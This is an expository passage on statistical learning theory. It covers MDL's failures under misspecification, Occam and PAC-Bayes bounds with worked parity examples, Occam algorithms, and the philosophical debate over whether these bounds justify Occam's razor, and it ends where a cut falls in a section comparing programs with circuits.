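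The two-part code allows the learner to keep h and list the exceptions instead. Under purely random label noise, the learner's error on any fixed problem approaches that of the best rule as the sample grows. But Zhu and Srebro note that no single sample size is enough for all problems whose best rule has a given length. The exactly fitting program is also longer than the two-part description of h by only a constant and a few multiples of log m, because the seed and the list of exceptions each take about m × H(p) bits.

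### When no available model is right

*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs problems in which the two-part code keeps choosing a bad rule however many examples arrive. In one of them, each input is an endless row of bits, numbered from 0, and each available rule copies one bit. Bit 0 equals the label 80% of the time. On 40% of examples, all the other bits equal the label, and on the remaining 60%, each of them is a separate coin toss. Every rule except the one that copies bit 0 therefore errs on 30% of examples.

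Out of 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. The chance that a particular bit matches the label on all of them is 2^(−600), so one of the first 2^600 or so bits probably does. Naming that bit takes a little over 600 bits, and the rule that copies it has no exceptions to list. The rule that copies bit 0 is very short, but listing its errors takes 1,000 × H(0.2), or 722 bits. The learner therefore chooses the first rule, which has an error of 30%, over the second, which has an error of 20%. More data widen the gap between the totals, which are about 6,000 and 7,200 bits at 10,000 examples. Making more of the examples hard can raise the error of the chosen rule to nearly 36%.

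Letting all the rules vote, as a full Bayesian would, does not solve the problem. Grünwald and Langford show that the Bayesian vote can have an error rate of nearly 26% even when the best rule's is 20%. This does not contradict the bounds on Solomonoff's total log loss, since good probabilities do not guarantee the fewest wrong labels.

A poor choice of language could explain the failure in the first construction. A general-purpose language contains a short program that checks whether bits 1 to 50 agree, outputs their shared value if they do, and otherwise copies bit 0. That program errs on only 12% of cases. In Grünwald and Langford's second construction, bit 0 is wrong only on hard examples, so no rule can beat copying it, and the two-part code still fails. The remaining fault is the assumption of a single error rate for all inputs.

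Real labels often violate that assumption, and the pseudo-random corrections of Manoj and Srebro show why a universal language gives no protection. Suppose half of a set of photographs are sharp and correctly labelled, and the other half are blurry, with 20% of their labels wrong. The best rule errs on 10% overall, so listing its exceptions takes 469 bits per 1,000 examples. A program that makes pseudo-random corrections to the blurry photographs needs a seed of about 361 bits per 1,000 examples and leaves no exceptions. With enough examples, the saving exceeds the length of the extra code that tells blurry from sharp. The longer program then has the smaller total description length, although it errs on 16% of new photographs.

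An obvious fix is to let the error rate vary with the input. Grünwald and Langford mention decision trees, for which Bayesians usually allow a separate noise rate in each leaf. This avoids the inconsistency, but it makes the set of models much larger, and the learner may need far more data.

Defenders of MDL can also blame its failures on the code used to describe the rules. In the 2004 version of their paper, Grünwald and Langford recall an earlier dispute in which Kearns and colleagues found that two-part MDL performed badly in experiments on a classification problem. Viswanathan and colleagues answered that the code had ignored the precision of the parameters, and that MDL did well on the same problem with a better code. The failure on the constructed problems also depends on the code, because the proof requires the description of rule number k to take only about log₂ k bits. If it takes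 d times as many, the largest error that the proof can force shrinks by a factor of d, and the failure survives only where the best rule is already very accurate. But any sensible programming language needs only slightly more than log₂ k bits to name bit number k, so this code is hardly unreasonable for a program learner. MDL succeeds with almost any prior when the true distribution is among the models, but otherwise the choice of prior can matter even with unlimited data.

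Another objection is that Bayesian inference wasn't designed for cases where every model is wrong. Grünwald and Langford reply that people use it in such cases all the time, since they seldom know how the noise arises. When the two described their set of rules to three professed Bayesians and asked how they would proceed, all three proposed the conversion from rules to probabilities that leads to the failure.

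### What a stronger penalty repairs

The simplest remedy is to charge more for length. Zhu and Srebro study the rule that minimises

λ × L(h) + m × H(k/m),

where λ = 1 is ordinary MDL. Dividing through by λ shows what the change amounts to: the learner treats its m examples as if there were only m/λ of them. In the problem with easy and hard examples, λ = 2 raises the cost of the lucky rule from about 600 to 1,200 bits per 1,000 examples, and it no longer beats the rule that copies bit 0.

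For every fixed λ, Zhu and Srebro derive the exact worst-case error in the limit of unlimited data, over all priors and all distributions. If the best rule errs on 10% of cases, their formula gives:

| Penalty λ | Worst-case error in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 27.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% |
| 10 | 11.0% |

For λ = 1, Grünwald and Langford had shown that the worst-case error was at least 23.4%, but had no upper bound for MDL. As λ goes to zero, the worst-case error approaches 100%. The shortest program that fits the data exactly does much better in Manoj and Srebro's analysis because they consider one particular prior, based on program length in a universal language, whereas Zhu and Srebro allow the least favourable prior.

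No fixed λ brings the error down to 10%. To reach that level, λ has to grow with the sample size m, but more slowly than m/log m. The best rate in their bound comes from a λ of about √(m/(L + log₂ m)), where L is the length of the best rule. If λ grows at least as fast as 10m, the whole sample counts for less than a tenth of an example, and the learner may stay with a short rule that is barely better than random guessing.

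The repair holds for any distribution of i.i.d. examples, including those where the noise depends on the input. Earlier modifications of MDL by Barron and by Yamanishi are also provably consistent, as is choosing the rule with the smallest Occam bound on its error. All of these methods need more data, however. With λ = 2, the learner switches from rule A to rule B at about 1,530 examples instead of 767, and with the λ that is best for a 200-bit rule, it switches at about 2,800. If the noise is the same for every input, those extra examples were unnecessary. The learner also doesn't know the length of the best rule in advance, so in practice it would try several values of λ and compare the resulting rules on a held-out set.

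## The PAC guarantee for short programs

The worst-case errors of MDL apply in the limit of unlimited data, but a learner with 1,000 examples needs a bound that holds for that sample size. PAC theory gives such a bound for every program that fits the sample, and the proof requires little more than independence and the addition of probabilities.

### From one rule to all programs

Start with a single rule, chosen before the data arrive, and suppose that its error is above ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability below 1−ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all m correctly with probability below

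(1−ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

A rule that errs on 5% of cases therefore gets through 100 examples without a mistake about 0.6% of the time.

A learner, however, looks at the data first and then picks a rule that fits. If it has 161,700 candidates and each errs on 5% of cases, about 957 of them will fit 100 examples by luck. The learner needs the chance that any bad rule survives to be small. That chance is at most the sum of the chances for the separate rules, a fact known as the union bound. For N rules the sum is at most N × e^(−εm), which is no more than δ once

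m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that this version needs only a decision about which rules to consider, with no weights on them. But there are infinitely many programs, so N is infinite and the formula is useless. The prior solves the problem by giving each program its own share of δ. A rule of L bits gets the share δ × 2^(−L), and its error threshold is set so that

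e^(−εm) = δ × 2^(−L), which means ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A rule whose error exceeds its own threshold fits the sample with probability at most δ × 2^(−L). Adding up over all rules gives at most δ, because the weights of a prefix code sum to at most one. So with probability at least 1−δ over the sample, every rule that fits all m examples satisfies

err(h) ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

This result, the Occam bound, holds for every fitting rule at once, so it doesn't matter how the learner found its program or whether a shorter one exists. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) puts "prior" in quotation marks because nobody has to believe the weights. Badly chosen weights give the true rule a long description, which weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

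A version of the guarantee does not need a prefix code. Juba and Basich (2015), in *Lecture 6*, fix a maximum length of B bits in advance and count all strings up to that length. There are fewer than 2^(B+1) of them, which adds one bit to the length term in the bound. One can also replace L(h) with the Kolmogorov complexity K(h), but in practice a learner can only use the length of a program it has found.

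### Three hidden positions

In a hidden parity problem with three secret positions out of 100, a learner that knows the rule is a parity of three bits has 161,700 candidates. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence (ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01), it needs (ln 161,700 + ln(1/δ))/ε = (11.99 + 4.61)/0.05 = 332 examples.

A general-purpose learner has to write the rule as a program, for example:

```python
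def f(x): return (x[17]+x[41]+x[88])%2
```

This line has 38 characters. A line break and an end-of-text character, which makes the programs a prefix code, bring it to 40. At 7 bits per character, the program takes 280 bits, and the bound is (194.1 + 4.6)/0.05, or 3,974 examples. Each additional character adds 97 examples. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds 184, fewer than two more characters would.

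The rule is the same in both cases, so the factor of twelve comes entirely from the language. But the parity learner needs far fewer than 332 examples when the input bits are fair coin tosses. Every wrong parity then errs on half of all strings, so it agrees with m random examples with probability 2^(−m). After 24 examples, the probability is above 99% that all 161,699 wrong parities have been ruled out and only the exact rule remains.

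The bound is loose here because it also has to hold for input distributions under which wrong parities are nearly right. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 3%. A parity with one wrong position then errs on 5.8% of strings, and the learner needs about 172 examples to eliminate all such parities.

| Learner and inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 40-character program, any inputs | 3,974 |
| Known to be a three-bit parity, any inputs | 332 |
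| Known to be a three-bit parity, each bit 1 with probability 3% | 172 |
| Known to be a three-bit parity, fair coin tosses | 24 |

A learner that searches all programs cannot rely on 24 examples. Python has a built-in scrambling function called `hash`, and the line `def f(x): return hash((12345678,*x))%2` is also 38 characters long. The number in it can be any of 90 million eight-digit numbers, and if the function's outputs behave like coin tosses, about five of those numbers will reproduce any given 24 labels. The resulting programs match the true one in both fit and length, but they do no better than guessing on new strings. If all wrong programs of 280 bits erred half the time, 287 examples would be enough to eliminate them. The rest of the 3,974 examples guard against programs that are wrong on only slightly more than 5% of cases.

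Langford shows that no proof can give a smaller bound in general without further information. For any weights, sample size and number of training errors, he constructs a learning problem in which the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², almost the full δ that it allows. Each rule in his construction copies a different bit of the input, and each bit independently disagrees with the label at exactly the rate given by the bound. This result does not apply to the parity learner, because there we also know how often the wrong rules err.

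### Rules that make some errors

Now let the rule make k errors on the sample. The same division of δ works, with a different estimate of how likely a bad rule is to look good. Langford's simplest version is

err(h) ≤ k/m + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

again with probability at least 1−δ for all rules at once. The square root makes it much more expensive. To guarantee that the 40-character program's error is within five percentage points of its training error takes 39,738 examples, ten times as many as before.

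This formula gives a looser bound than necessary for rules with few errors. An exact calculation finds the largest true error rate at which a rule would still have probability δ × 2^(−L) of making k or fewer mistakes. Using a close approximation to this calculation makes a practical difference when a learner chooses between rules by their bounds. In the earlier comparison, MDL switched from the 60-bit rule A to the more accurate 200-bit rule B at 767 examples. A learner that minimises the square-root bound with δ = 0.01 switches at about 5,350. With a sharper approximation that Langford also gives, it switches at about 1,900.

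The PAC-Bayes bound extends the guarantee from one rule to a random choice among many. The learner picks a distribution Q over rules after seeing the data, and draws a fresh rule from Q for each new case. In place of L ln 2, the bound contains the relative entropy

KL(Q‖P) = the average over Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

where P is the prior, fixed in advance. If every rule in Q fits the sample, the average error of the drawn rules is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln((m+1)/δ))/m. Putting all of Q on one rule gives back the Occam bound with a small extra term, ln(m+1)/m. Spreading Q out can be cheaper. If a million different programs of 280 bits fit the data, choosing among them at random costs 260 bits instead of 280, while the extra term costs about 12 bits at 4,000 examples. The bound also works for rules with real-valued parameters, where any single setting has a prior weight of zero, and this is why later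 researchers used it to compute guarantees for large networks.

### Occam algorithms

A bound for whatever program the learner finds is only useful if the learner can find a reasonably short one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, show how little is necessary. For rules written in bits, their condition is this: whenever some rule of s bits generated the labels of m examples, a polynomial-time algorithm outputs a rule that fits them all and has at most

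p(s) × m^α bits,

where p is a polynomial and α is a constant with 0 ≤ α < 1. They call such a procedure an Occam algorithm, and prove that every Occam algorithm is a PAC learner. The Occam bound shows why. Substituting this length for L gives

err(h) ≤ p(s) ln 2 / m^(1−α) + ln(1/δ)/m,

which goes to zero as m grows. The condition α < 1 excludes the learner that memorises. A table of m examples, each an n-bit input with its label, takes (n+1)m bits, so α would be 1 and the first term would never shrink.

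The number of examples depends heavily on the exponent α and can be impractically large even when it is polynomial. Suppose the true rule has 100 bits, p(s) = s, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. An algorithm with α = 0 finds a rule of at most 100 bits and needs about 1,480 examples. With α = 1/2 it needs 1.9 million, and with α = 0.9 it needs more than 10^31.

Blumer and colleagues allow this slack because finding the shortest rule is often intractable. Kearns and Vazirani, in a 1994 textbook chapter also titled *Occam's Razor*, give an example where accepting a fairly short rule helps. Suppose emails are described by the presence or absence of 10,000 words, and the true rule is a conjunction of three conditions, such as "contains word 12 and word 407 but not word 9". One simple algorithm starts with every possible condition and removes those that some positive example violates. The conjunction of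 the remaining conditions always fits the sample, but it may contain thousands of conditions. The improved algorithm then repeatedly keeps whichever of these conditions rules out the most remaining negative examples, until no negative examples remain.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Greedy selection still finds a sufficient set of at most about 3 ln m conditions, where m is the number of examples. With 5,400 examples, that is 26 conditions, or about 380 bits, which is short enough for an error of 5%. The simple algorithm's output can take 15,850 bits, for which the Occam bound would require about 220,000 examples.

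The number of examples must depend on s when the learner searches all programs. Blumer and colleagues prove that a class of rules is learnable with one sample size for all its members only if its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. A program can produce any labeling of a finite set of inputs, if necessary by storing the labels in a table, so the class of all programs has infinite VC dimension if input length is unlimited. No single sample size is therefore enough for all programs, although a large enough one exists for each program length.

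*On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (Board and Pitt, 1992) proves the partial converse that learning also requires compression for classes whose rules can take a list of exceptions, such as programs, decision trees and Boolean circuits. The proof turns a PAC learner into an Occam algorithm by running it on examples drawn at random from the sample. The learner returns a rule that errs on a small fraction of the sample, and the algorithm adds those errors to the rule as exceptions. As the sample size m grows, the algorithm lowers the allowed error fraction slowly enough that both the rule and the list of exceptions grow more slowly than m.

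Board and Pitt's definition let the algorithm take δ as an input and produce longer output as δ became smaller. Blumer and colleagues' original definition does not allow this, a difference that many later researchers overlooked. Keinath-Esmail resolved the discrepancy in 2023 by replacing δ and s with a number that the algorithm computes from the sample size. This confirms the equivalence but does not change its practical meaning. Keinath-Esmail also notes that every polynomial-time PAC learner is an Occam algorithm if a few errors on the sample are allowed. One reason is that an algorithm cannot write out a rule with more bits than it has steps. "Short" in these theorems means only that the rule eventually becomes shorter than the data, so a large table of weights of fixed size can also qualify.

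*Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, replaces the length of the output with its conditional Kolmogorov complexity given the true rule. The union bound then only has to cover the rules the algorithm might output for the actual target, and there may be far fewer of these than there are rules of the same length. Suppose the true conjunction has conditions on 9,900 of the 10,000 words. The simple strike-out algorithm never removes a true condition, so once it has seen a positive example, only the other 100 words are in doubt, with three possibilities for each. About 2,290 examples are then enough, rather than 220,000. Li and colleagues remark that the greedy algorithm is better only for short conjunctions, although people believe it is always better.

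They also extend the converse to some classes whose rules cannot take a list of exceptions, by combining three rules in a majority vote. But their theorem gives no obvious saving for a search through all programs, because almost any program shorter than the true one might be the output.

### Testing on held-out examples

Many practitioners never use a bound of this kind and simply test the finished product on a held-out set. The theory for this is the first step of the Occam proof. If a learner has k finished candidates and one of them makes no errors on m held-out examples, then with probability at least 1−δ its error is at most

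ln(k/δ) / m.

An error of 5% with 99% confidence requires 93 held-out examples for one candidate, 185 for a hundred candidates, and 332 for 161,700. The last number is the same as in the parity calculation because a complete list of parities is a list of finished candidates. For candidates that make some errors, the square-root formula applies with ln k in place of L ln 2.

This bound does not depend on length, so a neural network with a billion weights that passes the 93 tests has the same guarantee as a 40-character program that passes them. For a user who already has a finished program and plenty of data, the held-out test is also a much better choice, because the Occam bound needs 3,974 examples to certify the same 5% error bound.

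Description length helps most when examples are scarce, because examples held out for testing cannot also be used to find the rule. Suppose the parity learner has 30 examples and holds out half of them. About five wrong parities will fit the remaining 15, so the learner may well pick a wrong one to test. With all 30, it would almost certainly have found the right rule. Langford says that, for some algorithms and problems, losing examples this way can raise the error from zero to one half.

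Langford also compared the held-out bound and the Occam bound on decision trees, using standard data sets. The held-out bound used a fifth of the data. The Occam bound used all of it, with a code that recorded the sequence of choices the algorithm made while building the tree. The Occam bound was sometimes better on the smaller data sets, and it was always informative, while Langford notes that many other bounds based on training data are not.

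The other advantage of the Occam bound is that it allows the same data to be reused. The held-out bound requires a program fixed before testing, so it no longer holds if someone edits the program after seeing its failures and tests it again on the same set. The Occam bound still holds for the final version, with the same examples, because it applies to all programs simultaneously. The only penalty for the edits is any increase in the length of the code.

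The PAC guarantee also gives a sample size before anyone has found a rule. The held-out bound certifies a successful rule once it has been found, but cannot explain why a search should succeed. Using such theorems to defend simplicity in general is controversial, and *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects to it.

### What can invalidate or limit the guarantee

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* describes the original theorems as constrained to noiseless, i.i.d. samples. The version with training errors doesn't require noiseless labels, or even a true rule, since Langford's proof allows the same input to appear with different labels. The independence assumption is harder to drop. If a data set of 4,000 emails consists of 400 messages with ten near-identical copies of each, the first step of the proof gives something closer to (1−ε)^400 than (1−ε)^4000, and the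 true bound is about ten times weaker than the calculated one.

The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose positions 41 and 42 agree in every string from that distribution. A parity program that reads position 42 instead of 41 then has zero error, and the guarantee for it is correct. If new strings arrive in which the two positions are unrelated, the program is wrong half the time. Preferring shorter programs doesn't prevent this, because the right and wrong programs are equally long.

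The language must be fixed before the learner sees the data. Suppose a user finds the 280-bit parity program on 3,974 examples and then adds a one-character instruction for it to the language. The program now takes 7 bits, and the formula gives an error bound of 0.24% instead of 5%, even though the program makes the same predictions. The user can still choose among several languages if they are listed beforehand and the bits needed to identify the choice are added to the program's length, which is three bits for eight languages. The prior can come from almost any source other than the sample, including the probabilities that a language model gives to programs.

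The 99% confidence means that at most one sample in a hundred leads to a rule that fits the sample but violates its error bound. This doesn't imply a 99% probability that a particular program found on a particular sample has an error below 5%, because that conclusion would require a prior that somebody believes.

Even when all the assumptions hold, an error rate is an average and doesn't show which cases go wrong. A program that computes the correct parity except on strings that start with five ones has an error of about 3% on random inputs, so it meets a 5% bound despite being wrong on all those strings. Someone who can choose the inputs, as a spammer can, may send only those strings. A 5% bound on the overall error also allows a program to be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the cases. Using the overall error to guarantee at most 5% error within that group would require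 a bound of 0.05%, which takes almost 400,000 examples for the 40-character program. Testing a finished program on 93 held-out members of the group would give the same guarantee if it made no errors.

The error rate also counts all mistakes equally. A spam filter that deletes one job offer makes as many errors as one that lets one advertisement through. If the user can set an upper limit on the harm from a single mistake, multiplying that limit by ε bounds the average harm per case. An acceptable average may still be of little use when a single mistake can be ruinous.

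## Whether the guarantee justifies preferring simple rules

Learning theorists have often presented the Occam bound as a mathematical defence of Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes the best-known version, from the 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues: "Occam's Razor produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations". The argument has three steps:

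- If a program fits the whole sample and is short enough for a sample of that size, its error is probably low.
- The reason for this is that the program is simple.
- So when two rules fit equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be accurate, or even true.

Everyone in the dispute accepts the theorem in the argument's first step, but the guarantee may hold only because there are few short programs. A small set of rules, fixed in advance, is unlikely to contain a bad one that fits the data by luck. If the size of the set fully explains the guarantee, simplicity is incidental, and the theorem doesn't justify preferring simple rules.

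### Small sets of strange rules

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that the guarantee comes from considering few rules, not from the rules being simple. He numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 200 examples, there are 46 such primes. A rule with an error above 5% fits all 200 examples with probability below 0.95^200, so the chance that any bad rule among the 46 does so is below 0.2%. The guarantee is this strong even though the last rule in the set has a number with more than 10^457 digits.

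A defender of Kolmogorov complexity can answer that these rules are simple, since "take rule number 199^(199^199)" is a short description. If a short program can list a set of N rules, each rule has a description only about log₂ N bits longer than that program. Rules chosen at random avoid this objection. For example, each of 46 rules could look up the first 13 bits of the input in its own table of 8,192 coin tosses, made before anyone sees the data. Almost certainly, none of these rules has a description much shorter than its table, yet the guarantee is as good as before.

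We can do the same with codes by designing a language in which the single bit 0 stands for one of these table rules and every ordinary Python program gets a 1 in front, which is still a prefix code. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, the table rule now needs 106 examples. In Python, where it takes at least 8,192 bits, it needed about 114,000. The three-position parity program needed 3,974 examples in Python and needs only 14 more in the new language. All these figures are valid because the designer fixed each language before seeing the data.

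Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David offered a bound of this kind in their 2014 textbook as a formal justification of Occam's razor. According to Sterkenburg's 2025 *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization*, they then corrected themselves, writing that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses" and that it is crucial to choose the description language independently of the sample.

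The one limit on the designer's choice is that the weights must add up to at most one. Only finitely many programs can therefore have more than any given positive weight, so every prior over all programs must give tiny weights to programs beyond some length. But that length may be a million bits, and the designer can rank shorter programs in any order, however perverse.

Shalizi also objects to inferring truth from predictive accuracy. When data are scarce, a model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one, because there are too few data to determine the correct model's details. He thinks a defence of the razor should explain why choosing the simplest theory leads to the truth better than, say, choosing the theory whose statement contains the fewest e's. The Occam bound cannot explain this, since it would support the second policy just as well in a language that gave short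 codes to statements with few e's.

### Herrmann's theorem and the reply

Herrmann (2020) proves a version of this objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*. An Occam algorithm in effect considers only some number C of the simplest rules. Herrmann defines an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers the C most complex rules, and shows that it needs the same number of examples. If the original theorem supported a preference for simple rules, his would support a preference for complex ones by the same reasoning. He concludes that learning requires a set of rules that grows slowly enough, and some assurance that the learner will output an approximately correct rule. He thinks this assurance depends on an unstated assumption that the rules are similar enough for one of the C to be close to the truth, whatever the truth is.

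In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis reject both the Anti-Occam algorithm and the similarity assumption. There may be no most complex rule, since one can always lengthen a program, for instance by adding a comment. Keeping only the shortest program for each rule would fix this, but finding that program is NP-hard for some classes of rules. Occam algorithms also don't need the rules to be similar. Their length limit is never below the length of the true rule, so they always consider the true rule. An algorithm restricted to complicated rules might exclude it unless the designer already knows something about it. Shalizi, commenting on the exchange, finds the Anti-Occam algorithms well-defined but dependent on the representation, and adds that the original Occam algorithms have the same dependence.

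A learner that tries programs from shortest to longest eventually reaches every program, while one restricted to 46 rules may never reach the right one, so the reply does identify a real advantage. Any numbered list of all programs has the same advantage, even one that begins with a million table rules. The order affects only the number of examples needed, which depends on how far down the list the true rule is.

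Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this, writing that description length is just a convenient choice and that other discrete quantities with a lower bound could replace it. They therefore agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms provide no epistemic justification for the razor, meaning they give no reason to believe that simple rules are true. They defend Occam algorithms on pragmatic grounds, as a workable way to learn when one knows little about the problem. They suspect that the remarks about Occam's razor in the 1987 paper were "decorative prose".

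They also regard the dependence on language as informative, because what a machine can learn efficiently depends on the language too. For example, it is NP-hard to find a rule that fits a sample and has the form "at least one of these three lists of conditions holds in full". But one can rewrite any such rule as a set of requirements, each met when at least one of three conditions holds, and finding a fitting rule in that form is easy.

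### Averaging over all labelings

Whether preferring short programs helps depends on the problems the learner faces. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, as stated in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), if all labelings of a finite set of inputs are equally likely, every learner has the same expected error on the inputs it hasn't seen. With two labels, that error is one half.

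Suppose the inputs are the eight three-bit strings, and the learner knows the labels of five. Eight labelings agree with those five labels, one for each way to label the other three strings. Each unseen string has label 1 in four of these labelings and label 0 in the other four, so any guess about its label is wrong in half of them. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded from such theorems that for every domain where the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate. Sterkenburg agrees, and concludes that no justification of Occam's razor can hold for all problems.

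The theorem is consistent with the Occam bound. Suppose a coin toss determines the label of each 100-bit string, and the learner sees 3,974 different examples. There are at most 2^280 programs of up to 280 bits, so the chance that any of them fits is at most 2^(280−3974), or about 10^(−1112). The bound holds because the learner practically never finds a short program that fits. If it does find one, that program still errs on about half of all new strings, because their labels are also coin tosses. The probability that a bad program fits can therefore be tiny even when a program that fits is almost certainly bad.

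Inferring low error from a good fit therefore requires assigning some prior probability to a short rule having produced the labels. A tiny prior is enough if the only alternative is that coin tosses produced them. Someone who initially gave the three-position parity a probability of one in 10^1000, and coin tosses the rest, would consider the parity overwhelmingly probable after it had fitted 3,974 examples.

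### The universal prior as an answer

Lattimore and Hutter reject the assumption that all labelings are equally likely. They note that it would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They use Solomonoff's prior instead, and consider the case where the inputs are all strings of n bits and the learner sees the labels of all but k of them. They prove that if n is large enough, some learner has an expected error below one half.

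If every label seen so far is 1, the learner in Lattimore and Hutter's proof guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it always guesses 0 or always guesses 1, whichever has the lower expected error. Its advantage in the proof comes only from the labeling that gives every input the label 1. The program for this labeling is so short that its weight stays above a fixed positive value as n grows, while the weights of the other labelings that match the labels seen so far shrink to zero. Lattimore and Hutter call the proposition "extremely weak", which seems fair because the learner sees nearly all the labels and may gain very little.

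This argument is circular if it is meant to show that simple rules are more likely to be true. The prior gives more weight to simple labelings, and the proposition shows that preferring them improves average performance under that prior. The result isn't completely trivial, because under some non-uniform priors all learners still perform equally well on average.

Lattimore and Hutter give a better reason to set random labelings aside, which is that no learner can generalise from them. A learner that bets on structure therefore loses nothing if the labels turn out to be random. This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, but it leaves open which kind of structure to bet on. Lattimore and Hutter say that their prior favours no class of structured problems over another, but that can be true only up to the constants in the invariance theorem.

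In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg rejects a related argument for preferring simplicity. Solomonoff's predictor favors simple continuations of the data, and its predictions provably converge to the true probabilities, so preferring simplicity seems to lead to the truth. Sterkenburg concludes that this does not justify the preference, because the predictor's apparent preference for simplicity is actually an assumption of effectiveness, a form of computability.

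The bound on the predictor's total squared error holds whether or not the true source is simple. It requires only that the source have some positive weight in the mixture, and a larger weight makes the bound smaller. A mixture that gave its largest weights to a million complicated sources would also converge, with a smaller bound for those sources and a larger one for simple ones.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a colour word, "grue", that shows how a concept's apparent simplicity depends on vocabulary. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. But "green" would seem equally contrived to someone who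 grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps blue and green in the definition. They would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen if not.

The same can happen with programs. Add a 101st bit to each input, x[100], which is 0 before some date and 1 afterwards, and suppose that all the examples come from before the date. Two rules then fit equally well:

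```python
(x[17]+x[41]+x[88])%2
(x[17]+x[41]+x[88]+x[100])%2
```

They agree on every example and disagree on every later case. The rule that uses x[100] is seven characters longer, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^49. Now consider a language whose programs receive a list y instead of x. The two lists are identical except that y[17] is x[17]+x[100] modulo 2. In this language, the same two rules, in the same order, are:

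```python
(y[17]+y[41]+y[88]+y[100])%2
(y[17]+y[41]+y[88])%2
```

The rule whose answers flip after the date is now the shorter one. One line of code translates between the languages, so the constant in the invariance theorem is small here, but it is large enough to reverse the choice. More examples from before the date would not help choose between the rules, but one example from after it would eliminate one of them. The PAC guarantee applies equally to both rules, and only for cases from before the date. Someone confident in the first rule has some knowledge about dates and labels, which they brought in when they chose the language.

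### What a learner can claim in advance

Sterkenburg accepts most of these criticisms but thinks that a weaker justification survives. His 2023 paper treats simplicity as a property of a whole class of rules, measured by the class's VC dimension. He rejects the premise that an individual rule has a simplicity of its own on which the theory could base a preference. The VC dimension doesn't depend on how the rules are written. For example, the set of all parities of 101 bits is the same whether one writes them in terms of x or y, so its VC dimension is the same too. However, this measure can't be used to choose between two parities.

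For a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Anyone who wants a strong guarantee therefore has a reason to use what they know about the problem to choose a class of rules with a low VC dimension. Their knowledge limits how far they can narrow the class, since a class with only one rule has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn.

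This argument alone does not help someone who wants to search all programs, because that class has infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg's sequel therefore considers learners that divide a large class into a sequence of smaller ones and penalise rules from the more complex ones, which he defends as a good bet. Suppose one learner treats all programs of up to 1,000 bits alike, and another gives shorter programs more weight, encoding each program's length in a header. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, the first learner needs about 14,000 examples. The second needs about 4,240 if a 280-bit program fits, and about 2% more than the first if only a 1,000-bit program fits. Favouring shorter programs therefore risks a small increase in the examples needed for the chance of a large reduction, even for someone who has no idea whether the true rule is short.

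The philosopher John Norton objects to such arguments on the grounds that a preference for simplicity only stands in for facts about the domain. Sterkenburg concedes that the theory gives no way to choose the sequence of classes, and that the guarantees are better when the sequence suits the problem. Choosing a sequence is therefore a bet that it suits the problem, and a learner could make the same bet on table rules by using a language that gives them the shortest codes. But Sterkenburg replies that the learner can find out whether the bet has failed. If it has to go far along the sequence to find a good fit, or finds only a poor fit, the sequence was probably a bad match for the problem.

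If a user chooses Python before seeing the examples and has 3,974 independent ones, then with probability at least 99% over the sample, every program of at most 280 bits that fits them all errs on at most 5% of new cases from the same distribution. If no program that short fits, a learner that has checked them all knows it needs longer programs or a different language. This guarantee doesn't assume that simple rules are more likely to be true. The chance that a program this short fits every example depends on the problem and on how well Python suits it.

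## How many examples programs save over neural networks

A rule that is short in Python may be long as a neural network, and the Occam bound then requires more examples. Pinon and colleagues study how large this difference can become by comparing a learner that searches programs for a Turing machine with one that searches Boolean circuits, which stand in for neural networks. Both learners choose the shortest description that fits every example.

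### Circuits as stand-ins for networks

A Boolean circuit consists of input nodes, which read one bit each, and gates, which compute AND, OR or NOT from the values of other nodes. One node outputs the label. The code for a circuit lists each node's type and the nodes that feed it. Naming one node among S takes about log₂ S bits, so a circuit of S nodes takes on the order of S log S bits.

The networks in this comparison have the same form as circuits, except that their nodes add, multiply or otherwise combine numbers of fixed precision. A small circuit can carry out each of these operations, and a few network nodes can imitate any gate. Translating a rule from one language to the other therefore lengthens it by at most a constant factor, which does not affect results about growth. This bound holds because the description of a plain network lists every weight separately, just as the description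 of a circuit lists every gate. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many places in an image, so its description could list them once, and the results do not apply to it.

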